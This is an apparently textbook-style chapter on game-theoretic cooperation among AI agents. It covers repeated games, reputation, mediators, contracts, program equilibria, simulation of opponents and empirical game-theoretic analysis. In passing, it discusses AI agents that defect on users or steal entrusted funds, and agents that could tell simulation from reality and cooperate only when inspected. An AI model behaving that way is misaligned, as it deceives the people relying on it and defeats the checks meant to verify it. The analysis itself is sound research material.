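Real agents might escape the market-report dilemma by talking and enforcing a deal, but the table doesn't represent enforcement. Two firms that can sign a binding contract, or that expect to work together again next week, are playing a different game. To find out whether they would cooperate, we have to add the contract or the repeated interaction to the model and find the equilibria again.

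An addition that makes cooperation an equilibrium is a *cooperation mechanism*. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, study four: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts. All four leave the players free to act as they could before, and none brings in extra payoff from outside. (Paying both agents a bonus for careful work would also solve the dilemma, but somebody would have to supply the bonus.)

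### Talk without enforcement

Suppose the agents can send each other messages before they choose. A's agent promises to work carefully, and B's agent believes it. B's agent still gets 4 for cutting corners and only 3 for working carefully, so it cuts corners. Game theorists call such messages *cheap talk*, because they don't bind the sender or change the payoffs. Cheap talk can't help when defecting is better whatever the other player does, but it can help in the stag hunt, where a hunter who expects her partner to go for the stag wants to go too.

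Tewolde and colleagues point out that two other devices fail for the same reason. If A's agent publicly commits to cooperating before B's agent moves, B's agent still does best by defecting. Private suggestions, like those that helped the two cars at the one-lane bridge, also fail. In both cases, B's agent can defect without changing how anyone treats it. The mechanisms that work all make the other side's behaviour, or a payment, depend on whether an agent defects.

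### Playing again

Suppose that after each report the client orders another with probability $d$, and that each agent can see what the other did on earlier reports. One simple strategy, called *grim trigger*, is to cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever.

If both agents follow it, each expects a total of $3 + 3d + 3d^2 + \dots = 3/(1-d)$. An agent that defects now gets 4 for this report and 1 for every later one, because both will defect from then on. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

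$$\frac{3}{1-d} \;\ge\; 4+\frac{d}{1-d},$$

which simplifies to $d \ge 1/3$. Defecting gains 1 today and costs 2 on every later report, so it doesn't pay if the agents expect at least half a report more.

The threat must also be one the agent would carry out. Grim trigger meets this condition because once both agents are defecting, neither gains by stopping alone. Tit-for-tat, which did well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, does not. Suppose B defects once and both agents otherwise follow tit-for-tat. If A retaliates, the two take turns exploiting each other, and A gets 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. With $d$ at 0.8, that is worth about 11.1 in total, while letting the defection pass would restore cooperation and be worth 15. A would rather forgive, so B has little reason to fear retaliation. An equilibrium is *subgame perfect* if the strategies remain best responses from every point the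 game could reach, including points it never reaches when everyone follows them. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that two grim-trigger players are in such an equilibrium but two tit-for-tat players are not.

At $d = 0.8$ the agents expect to produce five reports together. If we treat the whole relationship as one game and let each agent choose between grim trigger and always defecting, the table looks like this:

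| | Cooperate until betrayed | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate until betrayed** | 15, 15 | 4, 8 |
| **Always defect** | 8, 4 | 5, 5 |

An agent that meets a defector gets 0 on the first report and 1 on each of the four expected later ones, for a total of 4. The defector gets 4 + 4 = 8.

This game is a stag hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, but mutual cooperation is better for both agents. The one-report table was accurate for each report but wrong for the relationship as a whole because it omitted future payoffs.

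An agent now needs a forecast of its partner. If the partner cooperates until betrayed with probability $p$, cooperating is right when

$$15p+4(1-p)\;\ge\;8p+5(1-p),$$

that is, when $p$ is at least 1/8. For other values of $d$ the threshold is $(1-d)/2d$. At $d = 0.5$ an agent needs to be at least 50% confident in its partner, and at $d = 0.4$ it needs 75%, as much as the hunters did.

Repetition works only if the same two agents meet again, recognise each other and can tell who cut corners. They also must not know which report is the last. If both know that the tenth report is the last, both will defect on it, so neither has anything to lose by defecting on the ninth, and so on back to the first. Some games also happen only once, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give nuclear war as an example.

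### What else repetition allows

Repetition makes many other outcomes possible too, and a collection of results known as the *folk theorem* describes them. If the players care enough about the future, any average payoffs they could achieve through some pattern of play can arise in an equilibrium of the repeated game, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could jointly force on it.

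In the market-report game, an agent can hold its partner to an average of 1 by always defecting. The agents can therefore sustain any achievable pair of averages that are both above 1. For example, B's agent might work carefully on every report while A's agent cuts corners on almost two thirds of them. B would average slightly more than 1 and A almost 3⅔. B's agent would accept this because A's agent threatens to defect on every report otherwise.

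The folk theorem shows that good outcomes are possible but does not predict that they will occur, and the agents still have to settle on one of many equilibria. It also does not apply to agents that place too little weight on the future.

### Partners who change

On a large platform, two agents may meet only once, and then the victim of a defection cannot retaliate. With reputation, later partners can retaliate instead. Suppose the agents change partners after every report, and nobody cooperates with an agent known to have cheated. If every later partner knows about the defection, the cheater gets a payoff of 1 on each later report, as under grim trigger, so cooperation again requires $d \ge 1/3$.

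News may not reach everyone. Suppose each later partner hears about the cheating with probability $s$. A cheat that keeps defecting then gets 1 from partners who know and 4 from partners who don't, and the condition becomes

$$d\,s \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

At $d = 0.8$, word must reach at least 42% of later partners.

The record also has to show why an agent defected. An agent that defects on a known cheat is doing what the system requires, but in a bare list of actions it looks like a cheat too. Tewolde and colleagues use a rule that Robert Sugden described in 1986. Every agent starts out "good" and becomes "bad" if it fails to cooperate with a good partner. Defecting on a bad partner does not harm an agent's standing. To apply the rule, agents need to know who was good at the time, so they have to check their partners' records, those partners' partners' records, and so on. If agents lack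 this information, Tewolde and colleagues can still prove that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, but not that the agents would have reason to carry out their threats.

Cooperation that depends on gossip can disappear suddenly. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which players on a social network may learn from their neighbours who has defected. As Moon and Conitzer gradually changed the model's parameters, the largest group able to sustain cooperation shrank abruptly from all the players to none. So even when every agent on a platform cooperates, a small change in conditions could end all cooperation without the platform's designer seeing it coming.

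Reputation works only if identities last, because an agent that can return under a new name after cheating has no record to protect. The platform must also be able to settle disputes about who cheated whom, since a false accusation could do as much damage as a true one.

### Handing the decision to a mediator

A mediator is a third party that players can ask to choose for them. Its plan is public, so everyone knows what it would do in each case. Suppose the platform offers a mediator that cooperates for both agents if both delegate to it. If only one delegates, the mediator defects on that agent's behalf. These are A's payoffs:

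| A's choice | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperate | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Delegating weakly dominates defecting, since it is better if B delegates and no worse otherwise. If both delegate, each gets 3, and an agent that withdrew to defect would get only 1. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because A gains nothing by delegating if it is certain that B will defect. But this equilibrium is fragile, because even a small chance that B will delegate makes delegating better.

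Larger groups need a more careful mediator. Suppose three agents each have 1, which they can keep or put into a pool that doubles in value and is then shared equally. Each ends up with 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. Suppose also that the mediator does the best it can for whoever delegates to it. If two agents delegate and the third stays out, the mediator contributes for the two, since that gives each of them 1⅓ instead of 1. The third agent also gets 1⅓ from the pool and keeps its original 1. It prefers to stay out because it ends up with 2⅓ rather than the 2 it would get by delegating.

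*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports this pattern in a three-player game where the agents and the mediator learned from experience. Two agents delegated and the third exploited them. A mediator trained under additional constraints reached the best outcome for the whole group. In the example above, a mediator could prevent this exploitation by contributing only if all three agents delegate, because an agent that stayed out would then get 1 instead of 2⅓.

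Punishing the agent that stays out may also hurt those who delegated. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) illustrates this with agents reserving restaurants. To punish one agent for choosing its own restaurant, the mediator sends everyone else to that restaurant, and they all suffer from the crowding. This problem doesn't arise in the market-report game, because the mediator punishes a defector by defecting, which is also the best reply for the agent it represents.

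The firms must trust the mediator to follow its published plan. They must also be unable to take back a decision once they delegate it. Otherwise, an agent could delegate, wait for the mediator to cooperate for both sides, and then cut corners.

### Paying for defection

A contract leaves the choice with the agents but changes their payoffs. Suppose both firms sign a contract under which an agent that defects on a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2. A lone defector then gets 4 − 2 = 2, and a lone cooperator gets 0 + 2 = 2.

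| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better by 1 whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 1 would make cooperation dominant, and if the contract works, nobody ever pays. Once the agents have signed, they no longer need to predict each other's choices.

The agents do have to sign the contract, however. Accepting is safe if the contract takes effect only when both accept it, because an agent whose partner refuses is back in the original game. Players could instead bind themselves to make payments without the other's consent, much as governments do when they subsidise firms that cut emissions. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) cites a result by Jackson and Wilkie that when everyone can make such promises, the ones that would support cooperation may not be best responses,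 because players can use payments to steer one another. Tewolde and colleagues add that promises of this kind don't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Later work therefore has players accept a contract before it takes effect, or make their payments in small steps.

A contract may also divide the gains unevenly. In an example from *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026), mutual cooperation gives one player 7 and mutual defection gives her 3. When the players pay each other for cooperating, she gets less than 6 because the other player can set the terms in his favor. That is still better for her than mutual defection, but she would have had no reason to sign if mutual defection had given her 6.

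Contracts can create payoffs that were not available before, as Tewolde and colleagues show with a game like the one below. The other mechanisms can't do this. Suppose one agent can either do a job that is worth 10 to another agent and nothing to itself, or do something worth 1 to itself. However often they repeat this game, the first agent never gets more than 1 per round. If the second agent pays it 5 for the job, both end up with 5.

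All of this requires someone who can establish which agent defected and make that agent pay. The payment must also be worth about as much to the agent that receives it as to the agent that gives it up. Money between firms usually meets this condition, but an object of sentimental value may not.

### One theorem for four mechanisms

The four mechanisms work in different ways, but Tewolde and colleagues prove a single theorem about them. Let $s^*$ be a Nash equilibrium of some game, and let $a$ be a combination of actions that every player prefers to it:

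$$u_i(a) > u_i(s^*)\quad\text{for every player } i.$$

Then each mechanism has a subgame perfect equilibrium in which the players get the payoffs of $a$. For repetition and reputation, the probability of another round must be high enough, and reputation must include the records of past partners.

Here $s^*$ is mutual defection and $a$ is mutual cooperation. The theorem also covers the Traveler's Dilemma, where both agents prefer (7, 7) to the equilibrium (0, 0). The two nearly aligned agents could therefore provide a high-quality service if their developers gave them one of these mechanisms.

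The proof uses the logic of grim trigger throughout. The players follow $a$ as long as everyone does and fall back on $s^*$ if someone deviates. In a repeated game they fall back in later rounds, and with a mediator the fallback is part of the mediator's plan. In the contract version, each player that does its part collects a fixed sum from every other player. With two players, the payments cancel if both cooperate, and if only one does, the defector pays the cooperator. The contract for the market reports is an example with a payment of 2.

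Tewolde and colleagues also let the players propose mediators and contracts and vote on them. In the equilibrium they construct, every player proposes and approves the mediator or contract that leads to $a$, because the players would not use any other.

The theorem doesn't rule out bad equilibria. In all these versions of the dilemma, it is also an equilibrium for everyone to defect throughout and to reject any contract. A designer who adds a mechanism makes cooperation possible for rational agents, but can't conclude that they will choose it. (In Tewolde and colleagues' own experiments, language models cooperated far more under contracts and mediators than under reputation.)

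Conitzer and Oesterheld describe another approach, *disarmament*, for high-stakes games that the players face only once. Before the game starts, the players take turns giving up some of their options, and each checks that the other has done so before continuing. An agent that gave up defection all at once would invite exploitation, so it could instead cap its probability of defecting and lower the cap as the other side does the same. Deng and Conitzer proved a kind of folk theorem for players that can rule out mixed strategies in this way. Programs that can read each other's code could disarm by taking turns adding lines that each block some of their own remaining options.

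### Programs that read each other

If the agents can read each other's code, they can cooperate even in a single meeting with no contract or mediator. In a *program game*, each developer submits a program to play on their behalf. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then chooses an action. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) tests language models in program games, which it calls "open-source games".

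Conitzer and Oesterheld give an example with two charitable funds that each have a final $10,000 to donate. Both value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units and doesn't care about the other town's streets. If both spend the money on their own towns, each gets 30,000 units, and if both spend it on global warming, each gets 40,000. But a fund that spends on its own town while the other spends on global warming gets 50,000, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The funds might publish the code of the AI systems that manage their money because donors demand transparency.

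The players in a program game are the developers, and their strategies are programs. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) calls the program meta-game. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because if B's developer submits a program that always defects without reading A's program, A's developer can't do better than to submit the same.

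The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both developers submit this program, each gets 3. If one developer submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first developer gets at most 1, so it is an equilibrium for both to submit this program. Oesterheld told Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that researchers first proposed the idea around 1984 and then reinvented it about three times.

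This equilibrium is easy to break. Both programs defect if B's program contains one extra space, or if it says "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" instead of "if they are the same, cooperate; otherwise defect", which means the same thing. Developers who can talk beforehand may agree on an exact text, but the funds' programs would probably contain different code for their different causes. Programs can exploit looser tests of the text. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which programs searched each other for particular words. He thinks the winner contained the right words and defected anyway.

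A more robust program looks for a mathematical proof about what the other program will do. One version cooperates if it can prove the statement "if this program cooperates, the other program cooperates too". The proof is immediate when the other program is an exact copy, because both halves of the statement are then the same claim. It is still easy if the copy has extra spaces or a different layout.

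Barasz and colleagues proposed a version in 2014 that cooperates if it can prove that the other program cooperates. Two such programs cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if statement P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so P would be true. The system can prove this if-then statement, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both programs cooperate. Andrew Critch later showed that a similar argument works for programs that search only for proofs up to some length, provided the limits are high enough.

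The outcome depends on which proof the programs look for. If each program instead defects when it can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperates, the same reasoning leads both to defect. Filan compared the choice to setting up a good or a bad self-fulfilling prophecy. The greater difficulty in practice is that it may be impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

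### Programs that run each other

A program can also predict its opponent's action by running the opponent's code. If two programs each simply ran the other and copied its action, they would never finish, like the two programs predicting each other in matching pennies. Oesterheld's 2019 solution is a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability $e$. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action.

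When two of these programs meet, A's program will probably simulate B's, which will probably simulate A's, and so on. Each simulation has probability $e$ of being the last, so the chance that the chain is longer than $k$ steps is $(1-e)^k$, which approaches zero as $k$ grows. With $e$ at 1%, the chain contains 99 simulations on average. The last program in the chain cooperates without simulating the other, the one before it copies that action, and so on back to the start, so both programs cooperate.

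A program that always defects does poorly against this one. It gets 4 if Oesterheld's program cooperates without looking and 1 otherwise, for an average of

$$4e + 1(1-e) = 1+3e.$$

With $e$ at 1%, that is 1.03, against 3 for cooperating. Defecting only some of the time doesn't help either. A program that defects with probability $x$ gains $x$ directly but loses 3 whenever the simulation shows it defecting, so its average payoff is

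$$3 + x - 3(1-e)x = 3-(2-3e)x.$$

No amount of defection benefits an agent as long as $e$ is at most 2/3, which means the probability of running another simulation, $1-e$, is at least 1/3. This is the same limit as for repeated market reports.

The two limits agree because the simulations form a kind of imaginary repeated game. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) builds on this connection. Cooperating without running a simulation corresponds to the first round, and copying a simulated action corresponds to copying the other player's last move, as in tit-for-tat. A developer can use the same method to write programs based on other repeated-game strategies that react only to the last move.

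With three players, the original design may never stop running, because each program would have to simulate two others, each of those would simulate two more, and so on. If $e$ is 1%, the chance that the process stops is only about 1%. Cooper and colleagues' programs first use a list of random numbers to determine which round of the imaginary game they are in. They then simulate all the programs in earlier rounds, passing on only the later part of the list, so that the chain must end. They store results to avoid running the same simulation twice.

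Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for programs that all read from the same random list. These programs can reach nearly every outcome available to programs that compare their text, and they don't need identical code. Some of these outcomes are unequal. In an example Oesterheld gave Filan, one player cooperates 60% of the time while the other always cooperates. With the market-report payoffs, the first would average 3.4 and the second 1.8.

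Programs without a shared list can't reach some outcomes. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates who share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10, but a pirate who defects alone gets 14. Two pirates who both hire a lawyer can enforce a split that gives everyone 9. Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability ¾. The other two can each detect this at most ¾ of the time, and because they draw their random numbers separately, they both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time. The first pirate then averages 10.75, more than the 10 from full cooperation. If the others punish by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages about 10.66. Without shared randomness, no programs of this general type can make full cooperation an equilibrium.

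The market-report agents don't have this problem. Cooperating always gives the partner 3, and defecting always gives the agent itself 1, so each agent's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff. Cooper and colleagues prove that independent random numbers are enough for games of this kind.

Another possible weakness of Oesterheld's program is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn 4. Filan found this sad, and pointed out that most things are not agents, so a program should be able to tell when its choice makes no difference to the other side. Oesterheld was less sure, because a rival developer might sometimes submit the unconditional cooperator and otherwise submit a program that checks how its opponent treats unconditional cooperators. A program that exploited unconditional cooperators would then lose the cooperation of the program that checks.

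Program games assume that each side can read or run the other's code, that the code shown is the code that will act, and that both sides want to reveal it. Many trading firms already let programs make their decisions, but they have little reason to show competitors how those programs work, because one firm's gain is usually another's loss. Human institutions such as governments are a partial comparison, since others can learn something about how a government will act from its constitution and published policies.

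### Paying to simulate the other side

Often only one side can examine the other, and this takes effort. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) consider Alice, who is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses everything and the company takes $150,000. Without further information, Alice expects the company to cheat, so she declines.

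Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do. If she always simulated, the company would always cooperate. But then she could save the fee by trusting it blindly, and the company would be tempted to defect again. In the resulting equilibrium, Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6, and the company defects 7% of the time. The company gains $25,000 on average whether it cooperates or defects, since defecting gains it $150,000 but only in the 1/6 of cases where Alice doesn't simulate. Alice gains $16,250 on average whether she simulates or not. Both do better than if she had walked away, though walking away remains an equilibrium.

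Lowering the price of simulation makes the company defect less often, without changing how often Alice simulates. At a price of $1,000, she would still simulate 5/6 of the time, because that rate keeps the company indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but the company would defect only 1% of the time. If the price rises above $20,000, simulating is no longer worthwhile and she walks away.

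Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation, if it uses few enough resources, makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players when a lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle. More precisely, both players must do better if the simulated player can credibly commit to an action in advance, and the theorem excludes certain games with ties. It doesn't apply to the market-report game, because A's agent still does best by defecting after it simulates B's agent and learns that B's will cooperate. B's agent also needs some assurance about A's, which one-way simulation doesn't provide.

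Simulation can also make things worse, even for the player who uses it. In one of Kovařík and colleagues' games, the simulator would get 2 and the other player 1 if simulation were unavailable. With simulation, the other player can commit to a different action, knowing that the simulator will see it and adapt. The simulator then gets 1 and the other player gets 2.

In another example, the ability to simulate the other player leaves both worse off. Two people can start a business together that gives each of them 100. The second keeps her share in an account with a four-letter password. The first could try to steal it, but there are 456,976 possible passwords and a wrong guess means prison, so he doesn't try. If he could easily simulate her, he would learn the password and take the money. She would expect this and refuse to start the business, so neither would gain the 100.

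Alice's simulation revealed exactly what the AI was going to do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) examines simulations that reveal only the probabilities of the AI's actions. In its example, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000, and she can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot first. If the robot cooperates, each side makes $20,000, and if it defects, it takes the whole loan. Bob can have the robot cooperate just over 5/6 of the time. Once Alice has paid for the simulation, she would still lend, because her expected gain from lending is slightly above zero. But that gain is too small to cover the fee. Alice foresees this, so she doesn't simulate, and without a simulation she doesn't lend.

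The benefit returns if Alice can also choose a safer arrangement, in which each side makes only $10,000 if the robot cooperates and the robot can steal only $25,000 if it defects. She prefers this arrangement if the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time. Because the arrangement is worse for Bob, he has a reason to keep the rate at about 88%, where Alice's expected gain from lending in full is almost $6,000, enough to cover the fee. In the resulting equilibrium, Bob still sometimes sends a robot that always defects, but only rarely when simulation is cheap.

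Anyone who relies on simulation must also be sure they are simulating the right agent. The other party might hand over fake code, or change the code after sharing it. The agent must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real interaction, or it could cooperate only when simulated. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer expect this condition to become harder to meet as situations become more complicated and AI agents become more capable.

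## Building and solving games of realistic size

The games so far have had two or three players and a few strategies, so we could find their equilibria by hand. A platform where AI agents trade services might have hundreds of agents, each running a program that can behave in countless ways. A game-theoretic model of the platform is *tractable* if it is small enough to write down, estimate and solve.

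### Counting the combinations

Suppose ten agents each choose one of five strategies. They can do this in $5^{10}$ = 9,765,625 ways. If the agents are interchangeable, so that a payoff depends only on how many of the others choose each strategy, the number of combinations drops to

$$\binom{10+5-1}{10}=1{,}001.$$

The saving matters most when the payoffs have to come from simulations. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) describes a simulated supply chain in which a single run took seven hours of processor time. At that rate, running every combination once for ten agents with five strategies each would take one processor about 7,800 years if the agents differ, and less than ten months if they are interchangeable. Buyers are not interchangeable with sellers, but the buyers may be interchangeable with one another, and so may the sellers. In that case, five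 buyers and five sellers with five strategies each have 15,876 combinations.

An analyst can shrink the game further by grouping agents into blocs. With ten agents, each one might treat the other nine as three blocs of three that act alike, which leaves only 175 combinations to simulate. One study that Wellman and colleagues cite used four or six players to stand for as many as 216 traders, with small errors. But the approximation can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case. Suppose a project succeeds only if at least five of the ten agents contribute. An agent's contribution is decisive only when exactly four others contribute, which cannot happen in the reduced game because the others contribute in blocs of three.

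### From whole programs to a metagame

Even two agents have far too many possible programs to list. *Empirical game-theoretic analysis*, which Michael Wellman's group at the University of Michigan did much to develop, starts with a few programs and adds more as needed. Each strategy in the resulting *metagame* is a policy, a complete program for playing the underlying game, and the analyst measures the payoffs by running the policies against each other.

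Take the two market-report agents again, with an average of five reports ahead of them. The analyst might begin with two policies, "always cooperate" and "cooperate until betrayed". Every pairing produces careful work throughout, so every cell of the table contains 15, 15, and every pair of policies is an equilibrium. Suppose the software that solves the table returns "always cooperate" for both agents. The analyst now searches for a policy that does better against this solution and finds "always defect", which gets 4 on each of five reports. With the new policy added, A's payoffs are:

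| A's policy | B always cooperates | B cooperates until betrayed | B always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Cooperate until betrayed | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Always defect | 20 | 8 | 5 |

Both agents cooperating unconditionally is no longer an equilibrium, but the game has one equilibrium in which both cooperate until betrayed and another in which both always defect. The search ends when the software returns either of these, because no policy does better against it. Two analysts following the same procedure could therefore report different payoffs, one 15 and the other 5.

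The *double oracle* method adds a best response to the current equilibrium in each round. In 2017, Marc Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind generalised it as *policy-space response oracles*, which train each new policy by deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error. Their method can also train against other mixtures of the existing policies, because a policy trained only against the current equilibrium may do badly against other opponents. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), a language model writes the new policies as code that people can read.

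Each step leaves something out. The simulator omits parts of the real platform, and the first choice of policies omits every other program the firms could have written. Once a policy has become a single row, the table no longer shows what happens within a relationship, or whether an agent would still want to carry out its threat after a betrayal. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) describes a variant that stores the metagame as a tree of moves, which makes it possible to check such threats. Averaging over runs hides how much the payoffs vary. Solving the table usually yields only one of several equilibria, and a search that finds no better policy doesn't prove that none exists.

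### How wrong the answer can be

We can put a limit on the damage from inaccurate payoffs. Suppose every estimated payoff $\hat u$ is within $h$ of the true payoff $u$, and $s$ is an exact equilibrium of the estimated game. If a player deviates to some other strategy in the table, giving the combination $s'$, then

$$u(s')-u(s)\;\le\;\bigl(\hat u(s')+h\bigr)-\bigl(\hat u(s)-h\bigr)\;\le\;2h,$$

because the deviation doesn't pay in the estimated game. So nobody can gain more than $2h$ by switching to another strategy in the table. Theorists call the most that any player could gain by switching the *regret* of a combination of strategies.

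Under a standard statistical bound that Wellman and colleagues give, estimating every payoff in the one-report table to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 4,100 runs of each combination. The ten-agent game, with 1,001 combinations and the same range of payoffs, needs about 9,500 runs of each, so the number of runs per combination grows much more slowly than the table. Such bounds are cautious. In a small auction game with 20 runs per combination, the bound allowed payoff errors of about 5.6, but the regret of the estimated equilibrium was 0.01.

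No such limit applies to strategies left out of the table. In the first version of the market-report metagame, the payoffs were exactly right, but an agent could gain 5 by switching to "always defect", which the table omitted. Leaving out a strategy is more dangerous than forgetting a state of the world, which may be too improbable to do much harm, because an agent that discovers the strategy will use it exactly when it benefits from doing so.

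Adding strategies doesn't necessarily bring the answer closer to the truth, either. Wellman and colleagues illustrate this with a symmetric game in which the row player's payoffs are:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **2** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **3** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **4** | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

If the analyst adds the strategies in numerical order, the newest one is always the equilibrium of the table so far. Its regret in the full game is 3, then 4, then 5, and finally 0. A search that always found the best response would go straight from strategy 1 to strategy 4, but one that accepts small improvements could add all four in order and seem to be getting worse until it reached strategy 4.

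In the Traveler's Dilemma, even the best response is only one level lower, so a search that starts from quality 7 adds 6, then 5, and so on to 0. The regret stays at 1 for seven rounds while each agent's payoff falls from 9 to 2. An analyst who stops as soon as nobody can gain more than 1 would stop at the start and report a high-quality service. That report would be badly wrong unless the agents ignore gains of 1.

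### Which policies spread

A metagame can also describe a large population in which successful policies become more common. In *replicator dynamics*, a model from evolutionary biology, a policy's share grows in proportion to the difference between its payoff and the population's average.

Suppose a share $p$ of the agents on a platform cooperate until betrayed and the rest always defect, and that agents are paired at random for relationships of five reports on average. A cooperator gets $15p+4(1-p)=4+11p$ and a defector gets $8p+5(1-p)=5+3p$. The share of cooperators then changes at the rate

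$$\dot p = p(1-p)(8p-1).$$

This rate is positive when $p$ is above 1/8, the same threshold as for a single agent unsure about its partner. Cooperators take over the population if they start above that threshold and die out if they start below it. If each step changes $p$ by a tenth of this rate, a population that starts with 20% cooperators passes 99% after 18 steps. When agents meet for a single report, the rate is $-p(1-p)$, and cooperators die out from any starting share below 100%.

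The equation can't introduce a policy that nobody is using, so the result depends on which policies the analyst included. When there are no defectors, agents that always cooperate earn as much as conditional cooperators, so their share may rise by chance. If it passes 7/12, a few newly arrived defectors earn more than 15 on average and begin to spread. The population looked safe in the two-policy model only because that model didn't include unconditional cooperators.

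Analysts often solve metagames by running replicator dynamics from several different starting mixtures of strategies. If the strategies' shares settle at a stable point, that point is a Nash equilibrium, but the shares may also cycle forever. The dynamics are closely related to some standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, so they roughly model agents that learn by trial and error. Tewolde and colleagues apply them to language models, using payoffs from matches between every combination of models.

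### What a computer can solve quickly

Once the table is filled in, how hard it is to solve depends on the kind of game and the kind of solution. The easiest case is a two-player game in which one player wins what the other loses. In matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a player who wants the coins to match chooses the probability $x$ of heads that maximises her guaranteed payoff $v$:

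$$\text{maximise } v \quad\text{subject to}\quad v\le x,\quad v\le 1-x,\quad 0\le x\le 1.$$

The answer is $x=v=\tfrac12$. The problem is a *linear program*, in which the goal and the constraints use only weighted sums of the unknowns, and computers solve very large ones efficiently. Choosing among equilibria isn't a problem here, because any equilibrium strategy in such a game is as good as any other.

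Correlated equilibria, in which a device privately suggests an action to each player, are also solutions of a linear program, even when the players' interests partly agree. Recall the two cars at the one-lane bridge, which get 6 each if both yield, 7 and 2 if only one goes, and 0 if both go. Let $\pi_{YG}$ be the probability that the device tells the first car to yield and the second to go, and so on. The first car follows its suggestion if

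$$6\pi_{YY}+2\pi_{YG}\ge 7\pi_{YY}, \qquad 7\pi_{GY}\ge 6\pi_{GY}+2\pi_{GG}.$$

The first condition applies when the suggestion is to yield, and the second applies when it is to go. They simplify to $2\pi_{YG}\ge\pi_{YY}$ and $\pi_{GY}\ge 2\pi_{GG}$. The second car's conditions are the same with the cars swapped, so $2\pi_{GY}\ge\pi_{YY}$ and $\pi_{YG}\ge 2\pi_{GG}$. The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1.

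To get the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, $12\pi_{YY}+9\pi_{YG}+9\pi_{GY}$, the device should tell both cars to yield half of the time and let each car go alone a quarter of the time. Each car then averages 5.25, compared with 5 when the device picks these three combinations equally often.

### Why Nash equilibria are harder

Without the device, the players choose independently, so the probability of a combination is a product of two unknowns, which makes the problem nonlinear. Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists but doesn't provide an efficient way to find it.

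Computer scientists place this problem in a class called PPAD, which *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) defines through a puzzle called End-of-Line. The puzzle is like a railway with a huge number of stations, each with at most one track in and one track out. A short program gives any station's neighbours. We start at a station with a track out but none in, and the task is to find an end. One must exist, because the number of stations is finite and the line can't run back into itself. Following the track always works, but the line may be exponentially long.

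PPAD consists of the search problems that can be efficiently translated into this puzzle. Finding a Nash equilibrium is *PPAD-complete* even with two players, which means a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. *Strategies for quantum-enabled Bitcoin miners* (2026) calls this strong evidence, but not proof, that the problem is intractable. Computing Brouwer fixed points is another problem in the class, and no one has found an efficient way to do it in decades. The Lemke–Howson algorithm finds an exact equilibrium of a two-player game, but its worst-case running time is exponential.

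Other changes to the problem affect its difficulty:

| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum game | Linear program |
| Any correlated equilibrium, or the best one, from a full table | Linear program |
| Any Nash equilibrium, two players | PPAD-complete |
| The best Nash equilibrium, two players | NP-hard |

An "NP-hard" problem is at least as hard as a large family of scheduling, routing and packing problems that no known method solves in polynomial time. Polynomial time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The last row matters most for cooperation, because a program designed to find any equilibrium of the repeated market-report game may return mutual defection. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that most AI research has concentrated on finding any equilibrium rather than a good one.

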